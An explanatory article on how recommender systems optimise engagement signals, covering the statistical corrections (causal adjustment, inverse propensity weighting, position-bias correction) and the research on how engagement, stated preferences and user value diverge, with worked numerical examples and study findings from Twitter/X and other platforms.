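# Correcting estimates of user satisfaction in recommender systems so that optimisation follows what users value

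## What recommenders optimise, and three ways the signal can mislead

A recommender system is software that chooses a few items to show a particular person from a collection too large to look through. Recommenders order the posts on Facebook and X, choose the next video on YouTube, and suggest films, songs and products on many other services. They work mostly from engagement signals, which are records of what users did with earlier items, such as clicks, likes, replies and seconds watched. Engagement differs from satisfaction, which is how good a user judges an experience with an item to have been. A platform usually has to ask about satisfaction in a survey. Value to the user is the benefit the system exists to deliver. It differs from both engagement and satisfaction, and no signal records it directly.

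Researchers at universities and the platforms have developed methods for correcting these signals, so that systems that maximise them come closer to giving people what they value. Understanding what these methods can and cannot do requires a rough idea of how a recommender works and a more exact idea of how a signal can mislead.

### The ranking pipeline

Most large recommenders work in stages because no computer can examine billions of items closely each time someone opens an app. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025), the platform usually removes items that break its rules, selects promising candidates with a quick, shallow computation, and then gives each candidate a numeric score for this user in this context. Google says that candidate generation at YouTube cuts billions of videos to hundreds or thousands, and scoring cuts those to about ten.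 Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced X's published code in *A Code-Level Audit of X* and found that X starts from about 1,700 posts. A last step adjusts the order, for instance to spread out posts from the same page, and mixes in advertisements.

The score is what the system optimises. Machine-learning models predict how likely the user is to take each of several actions, and a formula adds the predictions up:

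score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(like) + w₃ × (expected watch time) + …

Here P(click) is the predicted probability of a click, and the weights w₁, w₂, w₃ set how much each action counts. Changing the weights can change which posts rank highest. Bekavac and Mayer recount figures from Twitter's 2023 code release, in which a reply counted 27 times as much as a like, and a reply that drew a response from the post's author counted 150 times as much as a like. Counting a like as 1, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 27 × 0.005 = 0.235. A post with a 4% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.04 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.31, so it ranks higher even though it is less than half as likely to get a like.

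Real formulas have many more terms. Meta reports that the Facebook feed uses over 100 prediction models, some of which predict whether the user would call a post "worth your time" in a survey. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* reports that Twitter's formula gave a high weight to predicted negative feedback such as "not interested in this tweet", and that platforms change their weights often. Outsiders cannot determine X's current weights from its public code, which Bekavac and Mayer found depends on models and configuration values that X did not release.

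The staged design is no longer universal. *OneRec* (Deng, Wang and Cai, 2025) replaced retrieval and ranking with one generative model at the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, and *Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina, 2026) did the same on a part of Yandex Music that had used more than 15 candidate generators. But *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026) finds that generative models most often serve as the retrieval stage of a staged system. The objective has changed less than the architecture. Deng and colleagues report OneRec's success as a 1.6% rise in watch time. In January 2026, X described a feed whose ranking model is derived from its language model, Grok, but whose final score is still a weighted combination of predicted engagements.

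### Why platforms rank by predicted engagement

The first social media feeds showed the newest post first. Brookings' *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms* explains why that stopped working. The number of posts grew while users' free time did not, so the newest post became less and less likely to be the most interesting one, and people who wanted an audience could stay on top by posting constantly.

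Platforms then found that ranking by predicted engagement kept people on the service. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collected the public evidence after a workshop with staff from seven platforms. When Facebook gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2018, their time on the site was down 3% after ten days and still falling. In similar experiments in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users.

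All of these figures measure time spent or posts seen. Companies mainly care about retention, which is whether users come back to the service after a stated time. Several platforms told the workshop that chronological feeds also lowered retention, for months or years, but released no numbers. Cunningham and colleagues add that the comparison has limits. The ranked feeds used many terms besides predicted engagement, the "chronological" feeds kept some quality filters, and the experiments measured effects only on viewers, not on the people who post.

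Independent but weaker evidence supports the same conclusion. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that paid nearly 5,000 American X users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those moved to the algorithm scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on a combined measure of engagement than those who stayed, and were 5.2 percentage points less likely to report cutting their use of X. Moving people off the algorithm had no clearly detectable effect on engagement, and neither switch detectably changed wellbeing. So switching to the algorithm seems to keep people engaged without making them measurably better off. The algorithm also does not always maximise the time people spend. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*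 (2026), re-ranking feeds towards prosocial aims raised active time on X, though it lowered active time on Facebook and Reddit.

Engagement is a stand-in for outcomes that take longer to measure. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies track long-term outcomes by the quarter or the year, while a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months. Engagement can be measured within seconds for nearly every user and item.

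### Three faults in a signal

A number that stands in for something else can go wrong in ways that call for different remedies.

One way the signal can mislead is confounding. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate even if neither causes the other. For example, people with a lot of free time watch more videos this week and are more likely to return next month, so watching seems to make them return even when it doesn't.

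Selection bias is error that arises because the cases in the data differ from those left out. People mostly rate films they chose to watch, and they chose films they expected to like, so the average rating overstates how much they would enjoy the rest of the catalogue.

A signal can also mislead because of the measurement gap, which is the difference between the signal and the value it stands for. This gap can remain even when the signal is estimated without bias. For example, when a user replies to a post because it made her furious, the platform may log the reply correctly, but the reply is poor evidence that seeing the post did her any good.

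Writers on recommenders often use "confounding" loosely for all three problems, but statistical correction can remove only confounding and selection bias, and only with the right data. The measurement gap remains, because even a perfect estimate of how often people will reply doesn't measure how much they value what they are shown.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 X users about their personal values, using a standard list of 19, and scored the posts in each user's feeds against the answers. According to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), posts at odds with a user's stated values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts in line with them, and users were more likely to engage with content they disagreed with. The study makes it hard to treat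 engagement as a plain record of what people care about, although stated values are also a proxy, and people may reasonably want to read views they reject.

Evidence about the gap between engagement and quality can also suffer from selection bias. Cunningham and colleagues warn against measuring the relationship between the two only on posts that a ranked feed displayed. If engagement and quality are unrelated among all posts, and the feed shows posts that are strong on either one, then displayed posts that are weak on one will tend to be strong on the other. The feed's selection therefore creates a negative correlation among the posts it shows.

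### Causal graphs, and seeing against setting

A causal graph is a drawing in which each variable is a point and each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. The example of free time looks like this:

```
            free time
           /         \
          v           v
     watching ----> returning
```

The platform wants to know the strength of the bottom arrow. Its logs mix that arrow with the path through free time.

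In an invented example of this problem, half of users have plenty of free time. Of these, 80% watch a lot this week and 90% return next month. Of the other half, 20% watch a lot and 50% return. Within each half, heavy and light watchers return at the same rate, so watching has no effect on returning. But four in five heavy watchers have plenty of free time, so 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% of them return, compared with 58% of light watchers. An analyst who takes the logs at face value would wrongly conclude that watching a lot raises the return rate by 24 percentage points.

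The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for the difference. P(return | watch a lot) is the chance of returning among people whom we see watching a lot. P(return | do(watch a lot)) is the chance if we set everyone's watching to "a lot", whatever they would have done by themselves. Setting a variable deletes the arrows that point into it, so free time no longer decides who watches. If free time is the only confounder and the platform has recorded it, the second quantity follows from the logs:

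P(return | do(watch)) = Σ P(return | watch, free time) × P(free time)

The sum runs over the levels of free time and weights each level by its share of all users, rather than its share of heavy watchers. In the example, this gives 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70% for both heavy and light watching, so the false effect disappears.

A randomised experiment physically sets the variable by coin toss, which has no connection with anyone's free time. Without an experiment, the correction can account only for recorded confounders, and such corrections have a discouraging record. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora on how many advertisements to play. Researchers compared its results with estimates from a range of non-experimental methods, including some that controlled for many variables. The non-experimental estimates of the long-term effect were often biased,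 and some had the wrong direction. Estimates of how much weight a click or a like should carry in the score have the same problem. Cunningham and colleagues expect unobserved differences between users and sessions to bias these estimates in ways that nobody can credibly correct.

### Missing data and inverse propensity weighting

Selection bias is a problem of missing data, and the remedy depends on why the data are missing. Data are missing at random when the chance that a value is missing depends only on things the analyst has recorded. Suppose younger users skip a survey more often, but among people of the same age, those who skip it are as satisfied as those who answer. The analyst can then correct the average if they know everyone's age. Data are missing not at random when the chance still depends on the missing value itself after accounting for everything recorded, for example when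 users skip the survey because they are disappointed.

Whether a rating is observed tends to depend on how much the user likes the item. In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) point out that users pick what to watch and rate, the system picks what to show, and both favour items the user is likely to enjoy. To correct for this, they use inverse propensity weighting, a method from survey sampling and medical statistics. A case's propensity is the probability that it is observed, for example that a user rates a given film. The method weights each observed case by one divided by its propensity, so that rarely observed kinds of case count in proportion to their true share.

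Let there be n cases with outcomes yᵢ. Write oᵢ = 1 if case i is observed and 0 if not, and let pᵢ be its propensity. The weighted estimate and its expected value are:

estimate = (1/n) Σ oᵢ yᵢ / pᵢ

E[estimate] = (1/n) Σ pᵢ yᵢ / pᵢ = (1/n) Σ yᵢ

The step to the second line uses only the fact that oᵢ equals 1 with probability pᵢ. The propensities cancel, leaving the true average over all cases, including those nobody saw.

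Suppose 100 viewers would give a film five stars and 100 would give it one, so the true average is 3. Half of those who love it leave a rating, but only 5% of those who hate it do. The platform therefore collects 50 five-star ratings and 5 one-star ratings, which average 4.6. Weighting each five-star rating by 1/0.5 = 2 and each one-star rating by 1/0.05 = 20 gives the equivalent of 100 ratings of each kind, which brings the average back to 3.

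The method requires two conditions. First, every case must have some chance of being observed. If a recommender never shows horror films to a certain user, no weight can recover her opinion of them, because there is no observation to weight. Second, when the analyst has to estimate the propensities, the features used must explain the link between being observed and the outcome. If nothing on record separated the lovers from the haters in the film example, a model would give all 200 viewers the same propensity, 27.5%, and the weighted average would still be the incorrect 4.6. Schnabel and colleagues therefore distinguish systems that choose at random what to show, with probabilities the designers know, from services where users select for themselves and analysts must infer the propensities and cannot be sure of them.

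They took a set of film ratings in which they knew every true value, hid about 95% of them in a pattern that imitated real rating habits, and compared two flawed predictors. One mistook some one-star films for five-star films, and the other mistook the same number of four-star films for five-star films, which is a much less serious error. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars. Averaging over only the visible ratings gave 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse predictor look better. Inverse weighting with the known propensities recovered the true figures.

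Weighting the answers makes the estimate noisier. Satisfaction surveys can have response rates of about 2%, at which each answer represents fifty people and a few odd answers can swing the result. Schnabel and colleagues also describe a variant that divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n, which often steadies the estimate but adds a small bias.

### Goodhart's law

AI alignment is the problem of getting a system to pursue what people want from it rather than a flawed stand-in, and recommenders are one example of it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. This is now usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure". Selection is part of the reason. If an item's score is its value plus an error, a ranker that picks the highest of 1,700 scores will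 favour items with large positive errors as well as items with high value. If value and error are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, half of the winner's expected lead in score over the average item is error. The ranker still does better than a random pick. The problem gets worse when people learn to produce these errors deliberately. Cunningham and colleagues describe a 2019 internal analysis at Facebook, which found that administrators abroad, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American identity-based pages and groups, chiefly by reposting copied material that had already drawn high engagement.

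Optimising a proxy can eventually harm the goal it stands for. Facebook once removed several quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users, including those that demoted clickbait and ad-heavy pages. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. The industry participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop considered such reversals rare, but named changes to content quality signals as one area where they cluster.

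Statistical correction does not help here, because a ranker with unbiased estimates of clicks is better at finding whatever people click on, including any clickbait.

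## Deciding what the estimate is supposed to measure

Before correcting a signal, a platform has to decide what it wants the signal to measure. "Value to the user" is too vague. It could mean how much a user enjoys an item while watching it, whether she approves on reflection of having watched it, how much it benefits her over the following months, or what she says she wants to see more of. These targets can rank the same items differently.

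### Four targets and one user

Maya, an invented user, opens a video app after a late shift and watches a compilation of car crashes, a comedian's set and a back exercise routine. At the time, the crashes grip her most and the exercises bore her. The next morning she is glad she watched the comedian, thinks the exercises were a sensible use of ten minutes and wishes she had skipped the crashes. Three months later the exercises have cured her back pain, which matters more to her than anything she got from the other videos. When the app asks what she would like more of, she picks comedy, says she would not mind another crash compilation, and turns down more exercises because she already has a routine that works.

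| Target | Car crashes | Comedy | Back exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment in the moment | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Approval on reflection | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Benefit over months | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| What she says she wants more of | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |

A platform that trains on watch time measures something close to the first row. It can learn the second and fourth rows by asking her, though a small change in the question can change which of the two her answer measures. Benefit over months is arguably what matters most, but by the time anyone can observe it, nobody can confidently attribute it to a particular video. As the exercises show, a user can be grateful for an item and want no more like it.

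Choosing a target is partly an ethical decision. A platform that picks approval on reflection gives Maya's judgement in the morning priority over what she wants at midnight, and data cannot show that this is right.

### How more engagement can mean less value

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a mathematical model of a user whose preferences at midnight conflict with her preferences in the morning. They compare her to a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips or may be hoping that the host will take the bowl away, and a host who watches only the bowl cannot tell which. Economists use the term revealed preference for inferring what people want from what they choose. Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform that relies on this inference and whose only goal is to make its users happy, so its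 failures in the model do not come from greed.

The user sees items one at a time. Her reflective self, "system 2" in the paper, decides whether to open the app and judges what the session was worth. Her impulsive self, "system 1", reacts only to the item in front of her. Four quantities describe the situation:

- v̄, the value of the content, is the average benefit that the reflective self gets from an item while she is still interested.
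- q, the span, is the probability after each item that the reflective self still wants more. With probability 1 − q she is done, and later items give her nothing.
- p, the moreishness, is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, in which case the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to stop.
- W is the benefit she could have had by spending the time on something else, counted per item.

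A session has two phases. The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each brings a net benefit of v̄ − W. She then wants to leave, but stays for as long as each item hooks the impulsive self. This second phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs her W. Adding the phases gives:

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

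If the second quantity is negative, the reflective self foresees this and never opens the app, so both quantities are zero.

A longer session can come from a higher q, which helps the user, or from a higher p, which harms her. Suppose that v̄ = 2 and W = 1:

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds her interest longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
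| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

Two changes to a platform can both produce sessions of ten items, one worth 10 to the user and the other worth nothing. Both would look like improvements in an experiment that measured session length. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the content that maximises engagement always leaves the user with a net benefit of zero. If the platform makes its content any more moreish, she quits altogether, so engagement climbs steadily as moreishness rises and then collapses without warning.

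Recording every session length would not solve the problem, because the formula for session length is symmetric in p and q. Content with q = 0.8 and p = 0.5 produces the same distribution of session lengths as content with q = 0.5 and p = 0.8, but if v̄ = 4, the first is worth 14 to the user and the second is worth 2.

Moreishness is not always bad, because content that grabs people is often better too. Suppose each increase in p brings an equal increase in v̄, starting from p = 0, v̄ = 2 and q = 0.8. The user's benefit then rises from 5 to a peak of about 6.5, at p = 0.55 and sessions of about six items. A platform that maximised session length would raise p to 0.90, where sessions last more than fourteen items and the benefit has fallen to zero. Engagement is therefore a good guide to the user's benefit only until p reaches 0.55.

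The paper proves that whenever the content that maximises engagement is worse for the user than the best available content, it is either more moreish or has both a longer span and a lower value. The second case can occur even if the user has no impulsive self. A user who wants to fix a tap may get 6 units of benefit per item from two short, clear videos, for a net benefit of 10, or 2 units per item from a series of five rambling ones, for a net benefit of 5. The series produces more engagement because she takes longer to get what she came for.

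Engagement works well as a target when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. Kleinberg and colleagues put a limit on the loss in that case. If p never exceeds a small number α, and v̄ always lies within β of some typical value v₀, then by maximising engagement the platform costs the user at most

2β × (session length at the user's best content) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

With α = 0.05, β = 0.1, v₀ = 2 and ten items in the best session, the loss is at most about 2.1, out of a possible benefit of around 10. Nearly all of that 2.1 comes from the first term, so even small differences in value add up over long sessions.

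To find out which kind of content it has, a platform needs evidence from outside the session log. It can survey users after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the content probably has both high value and high moreishness. It can also insert break reminders. Users who are still interested will scroll past a reminder, but users who are only hooked get a chance to leave, so many departures right after a break suggest moreish content. Autoplay removes a stopping point, so if it lengthens viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

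The paper does not estimate how moreish any actual platform is. The model also treats the user's tastes as fixed and assumes she can foresee how good an average visit will be. Its most disputable assumption is that only the reflective self's preferences count. Once Maya's reflective self wants to stop for the night, the model counts every further crash video as a loss, however much she enjoys it.

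### Treating value as a hidden variable

A platform that accepts this diagnosis still has to decide how much a click, a like or a reply should count. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) proposes a way to work this out from data and applies it at Twitter, where Belli worked. The method draws on measurement theory, which social scientists use to study things they cannot observe directly, such as quality of life. It treats value as a hidden variable V, which equals 1 if the user values an item and 0 otherwise. The system should then maximise P(V = 1 | everything the user did with the item), and this probability replaces the hand-picked weights in the score.

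Behavioural data alone cannot determine what V means. The designers define it by choosing an anchor, one strong form of feedback whose relation to value they are willing to assume. At Twitter, they chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on something they value, so P(V = 1 | button pressed) = 0. They decided against the like button because people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

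One button can calibrate all the other behaviours. Suppose, for example, that half of all notifications are valuable and users press the button on 1% of notifications. Since they never press it on valuable ones, they must press it on 2% of worthless ones. Suppose also that they press it on only 0.2% of the tweets they reply to. That is a tenth of the rate for worthless notifications, so about a tenth of the tweets they reply to are worthless, and a tweet they reply to has about a 90% chance of being valuable.

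This calculation assumes that replying is related to pressing the button only through value. That assumption fails for clicks, because people often click on a notification to see what it is before they judge it. If users who click press the button 3% of the time, the calculation gives a 3/2 = 150% chance that the notification was worthless. Milli, Belli and Hardt ran into this problem when their simplest model produced negative probabilities of value for almost every behaviour. They fixed it with a causal graph in which clicking on or opening a notification has its own arrow to the button, alongside the arrow from value.

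The method needs three assumptions about the anchor:

- Whatever else the user did, her chance of pressing the button must depend on whether she values the item.
- Pressing the button must not cause any of the other behaviours.
- Once she has pressed it, knowing whether she first clicked or opened the notification must add nothing to what the press says about value.

Even then, the designers have to supply some numbers. They set the overall share of valuable notifications at one half, which they say mainly affects the scale of the results. They also need the click rates for valuable and worthless notifications, which nobody can observe. To estimate these rates, they compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones an algorithm had chosen, and assumed that none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones were valuable. If people click on 4% of random notifications and 6%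 of chosen ones, the click rate must be 4% for worthless notifications and 8% for valuable ones, since the two rates average 6% among the chosen ones. If half of all notifications are valuable, two-thirds of clicks are then on valuable ones.

The team fitted the model to three days of data on all interactions with Twitter's algorithmic notifications. A click implied a 65% probability of value, watching a video 77%, following a link 84% and a reply 93%. The model also captured combinations that a weighted sum would miss. A long stay in the app implied a 91% probability of value if the user had opened the notification from the phone's home screen, but only 64% if they had clicked it inside the app, where they were already browsing. When the team removed the arrows from clicking and opening to the button, most behaviours appeared to be evidence against value.

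These results are plausible, but the team also used plausibility to choose between models. They list five kinds of evidence that a measure is valid, including whether it predicts survey answers and what happens when a platform uses it, but they tested only whether the estimates were related to each other as theory would suggest. They report no live experiment with the new objective. They acknowledge that the comparison of random notifications with those Twitter's algorithm chose is also fragile. If Twitter had tuned the algorithm to get clicks, people would click more on the notifications it chose whether or not they valued them more.

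Replies are a good test of what the anchor measures. Epstein and colleagues compared the values expressed in posts that users engaged with to the values those users professed. The two matched well for likes and reposts, with average rank correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but barely at all for replies, at 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats. The exact figures are uncertain because the study recorded only 961 engagements, few of them replies. Still, the contrast with the 93% from the Twitter model makes sense. Someone who enjoys arguing with a post has no reason to press "See less often", so a model anchored on that button will count her angry reply as a sign of value. If the target were approval on reflection, the same reply might count against the post.

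### An audit of Twitter's ranking

If engagement and considered preference differ, people should say they want different posts from the ones an engagement-based ranking gives them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested this on Twitter (now X) in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users through an online work platform and collected 1,730 responses, since some users took part more than once. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets ranked by Twitter's algorithm and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated these tweets in random order, saying how each one made them feel, whether it was political, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. The last answer is their stated preference.

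The team registered its hypotheses in advance. The table gives the algorithm's effect compared with the newest-first feed, as listed in the paper's 2023 preprint. The unit is the standard deviation of participants' averages in the newest-first feed.

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Partisanship of tweets | +0.24 |
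| Hostility towards the opposing political side | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting more such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting more such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The share of tweets attacking the opposing side was 8.5% in the newest-first feed and 11.6% in the algorithmic feed. Users were asked whether they wanted more tweets like those they were shown, with "no" scored as −1, "indifferent" as 0 and "yes" as 1. The average score was slightly higher for the algorithmic feed overall (0.53, against 0.51 for the newest-first feed) but lower for political tweets (0.47 against 0.52). Twitter's internal experiments had found that the algorithm makes people spend more time on the service, but it did very little to give them more of what they say they want.

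Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranks by stated preference. They took the ten tweets that each person had rated highest, out of roughly twenty, and broke ties at random. This feed was happier than Twitter's and less angry, sad, anxious, partisan and hostile.

But the feed became less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Ranking by what readers said they wanted reduced hostility towards their own side but left hostility towards the other side about the same. The simulated feed also made no significant difference to how readers felt about either side. An earlier study of Facebook by Amanda Agan and colleagues found the opposite for race and religion, where ranking by stated preference reduced the share of posts from the user's own group. Favouring one's own political side may be a considered preference, unlike favouring one's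 own race.

Breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side removed much of the side effect. Hostile content dropped sharply, and readers did not see more of their own side. There were many ties to break. An average answer of about 0.5 means that at least half of the tweets got a "yes", so which of them made the top ten was often random. A platform could break such ties to serve a second goal while losing little on the first.

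The simulation could choose only from tweets that one of the two feeds had already put near the top. A platform with a larger pool might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome. The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey (53% were under 35, compared with 33%), and more of them were Democrats (56%, compared with 43%). They rated tweets one by one in a questionnaire lasting about half an hour, which is very different from scrolling through a feed. The audit captured only single moments, so it cannot show whether the effects last.

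The mismatch that Epstein and colleagues found between X's feed and its users' professed values supports the same conclusion. It arose in the ranking. Posts from the accounts that people followed had an average correlation of 0.30 with those values, compared with −0.15 for the kinds of post that the algorithm promoted from among them. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

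### Whether to trust what people do or what they say

Economists have traditionally trusted people's choices more than their survey answers. A user who watches a twenty-minute video gives up time she could have spent on something else, but she gives up nothing by saying in a survey that she wants more documentaries. She might say it to please whoever is asking, or because she would like to be the sort of person who watches them. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), a study of language models that draws on this literature, describes stated preferences as tending to reflect ideals and socially desirable answers, and choices as reflecting context and trade-offs. Maya may sincerely prefer documentaries in general and still need comedy after a night shift. A platform that overrides her choices to bring them closer to her ideals may be imposing its own taste.

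Some recent evidence supports this position. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), an AI system learned people's attitudes to risk either from their descriptions or from choices they had made. On average the choices worked better, and two carefully selected choices could be as informative as a description. General statements of taste also miss a lot. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the declared interests of 698 news readers with their clicks. The category they read most was among their declared interests 77% of the time, compared with 55% to 62% when those interests were randomly shuffled. But the overlap between their declared interests and their full set of top categories averaged only 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical lists.

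Much of this evidence uses behaviour as the standard of truth. A test of how well methods predict people's choices tends to favour data about choices, and it cannot show whether those choices were good for the people who made them. Choosing between gambles in an experiment is also more deliberate than letting the next video start. The news readers' clicks may differ from their declared interests because the declared interests were incomplete, or because the clicks were a poor guide to what the readers valued.

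The argument that behaviour reveals preferences because it takes effort is sound, but it applies to some behaviours much more than others. When a feed scrolls on by itself, stopping takes effort and continuing takes none, so watching one more video is weak evidence of what the user wants. Following an account or coming back the next day is more deliberate. Consistent with this, Epstein and colleagues found that people's professed values matched the accounts they followed and the posts they liked much better than the posts they replied to. A defender of revealed preference can accept this and still prefer behaviour to surveys, provided that the platform picks the right behaviours.

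Behaviour is also limited because people can choose only from what the system shows them, and better selection cannot remove this limit. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025), an economics paper, makes the general point that choices have the advantage of being real, while questions can cover options that nobody has yet offered. People also seem able to answer such questions well. According to *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), users of the film site MovieLens predicted more accurately than recommender systems how they would rate films they had not seen.

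A two-month experiment with live feeds suggests that users would not miss some of what engagement ranking selects (Northwestern University, 2026). It compared an engagement-based feed, a newest-first feed and one that demoted toxic posts and people who post constantly. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and participants reported enjoying the platform as much as before. Enjoyment was measured by survey, so this result will not persuade someone who distrusts surveys altogether.

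The charge of paternalism is harder to answer. Asking users what they want is less paternalistic than guessing it from their clicks, but someone still has to decide which counts when Maya's choices conflict with her statements. A platform that ranks purely by engagement has decided in favour of the choices. Ranking purely by stated preferences is also unattractive because, as the audit shows, it can narrow the range of political views that people see.

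Milli and colleagues conclude that a platform can use both survey answers and engagement, and several platforms already combine predictions of the two. It is much less clear how to combine them. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) notes that researchers know little about how users weigh the things they value against one another, yet a ranking formula has to weigh those things each time it orders a feed.

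## Correcting clicks for position and exposure

Most of a platform's evidence about what users value will be clicks and similar behaviour, however it defines value. Clicks depend partly on what users want, but also on where the recommender placed an item and whether it showed the item at all. Causal methods can remove much of the effect of placement and exposure.

### Position bias

People look at the top of a list more than the bottom, so they click more on items placed higher, even when those items are no better. This is called position bias. If a platform trains a ranker on raw clicks, items that earlier rankers put at the top look better than they are and tend to stay there.

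Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, correct for this in search results, starting from a simple model of a click. The user must first examine the item, and must then judge it worth clicking. If examination depends only on the item's place in the list, then

P(click on item i in place k) = pₖ × rᵢ

Here pₖ is the probability that a user examines position k, and rᵢ is the probability that the user clicks on item i after examining it. Dividing each click by pₖ, as in inverse propensity weighting, gives an expected value of pₖrᵢ / pₖ = rᵢ, which does not depend on position.

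In an invented example, a platform shows item A in place 1 and item B in place 5, 1,000 times each:

| Item | Place | Chance of examination | Clicks | Raw click rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 80% | 160 | 0.16 | 0.16 / 0.8 = 0.20 |
| B | 5 | 20% | 60 | 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.2 = 0.30 |

Item A got more clicks than item B because about 800 users looked at it, compared with about 200 for B. Among users who looked, a larger share clicked on B, so B ranks above A after correcting for exposure.

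Platforms rarely have a thousand showings of the same item in the same situation, especially when every user's tastes differ. So Joachims and colleagues don't calculate a rate for each item. They judge a whole ranking by adding up the places of the relevant items, where a lower total is better, and they estimate this total from individual clicks:

estimated total = Σ over clicks of (item's place in the new ranking) / (pₖ for the place where the user clicked)

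The clicks in the example give 160 × 1/0.8 + 60 × 2/0.2 = 800 for a new ranking with A first and B second. With B first, they give 160 × 2/0.8 + 60 × 1/0.2 = 700, which is lower, so B should come first. Without the weights, the totals would be 280 and 380, and A would stay on top. Each click counts separately, so the method works even if no search query occurs twice. It also doesn't require interpreting missing clicks, which could mean that the user either disliked the item or never saw it.

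The method still works if users click somewhat carelessly. Suppose that users who examine an item click on it with probability ε₊ if it is relevant and with a smaller probability ε₋ if it is not. The expected difference between the totals of any two rankings is then multiplied by ε₊ − ε₋, which shrinks it but keeps its sign, so the method still identifies the better ranking given enough data. This result assumes that ε₊ and ε₋ are the same for all items and positions. In practice, users tend to trust whatever the system puts first and click on it more readily, even after examining it. Joachims and colleagues suggest letting the click probabilities depend on position as well as relevance.

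### Finding out how often users look

The correction needs the examination probabilities, which may be impossible to estimate from ordinary logs. If B always appears in place 5, its click rate of 6% could mean that 20% of users look there and 30% of those click, or that 60% look and 10% of those click. In the second case, A would be the better item. Distinguishing the two cases requires showing the same item in different places.

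Joachims and colleagues arrange this by swapping the item in place 1 with one from a randomly chosen place on a small share of visits. If users click A on 16% of its showings in place 1 and on 4% after a swap to place 5, they must examine place 5 a quarter as often as place 1. These ratios are enough, because multiplying every pₖ by the same number doesn't change which ranking has the lowest total. Some users find the best result further down the list, but swapping is much less disruptive than shuffling the whole list, which would give the same information.

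The alternative is to fit a click model to existing logs. The analyst assumes a process such as the formula above and searches for the values of pₖ and rᵢ that make the recorded clicks most likely. Nobody has to see a worse list, but the estimates are only as good as the assumed process, and the logs must already contain enough variation in where items appear. The reasons for that variation also matter, because if a news site moves a story up the page as interest in it grows, the model may attribute the extra clicks to the higher position. Joachims and colleagues add that click models usually need many repeats of a query to estimate relevance reliably, although their own method uses such a model only to estimate the chance of examination.

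In simulations by Joachims and colleagues, overestimating these probabilities when they were small did little harm, but underestimating them could make the ranking worse, because a few clicks from low positions then received very large weights. For this reason, analysts often set a minimum probability, which adds some bias but makes the estimate steadier.

The same simulations generated artificial clicks on search results that human judges had graded, and about a third of the clicks landed on irrelevant results. An unweighted ranker trained on the raw clicks barely improved as the data grew, because more data cannot reduce a bias. The weighted ranker kept improving and approached the performance of one trained on all the judges' grades. With few clicks, however, the unweighted ranker was better because its estimates were less noisy.

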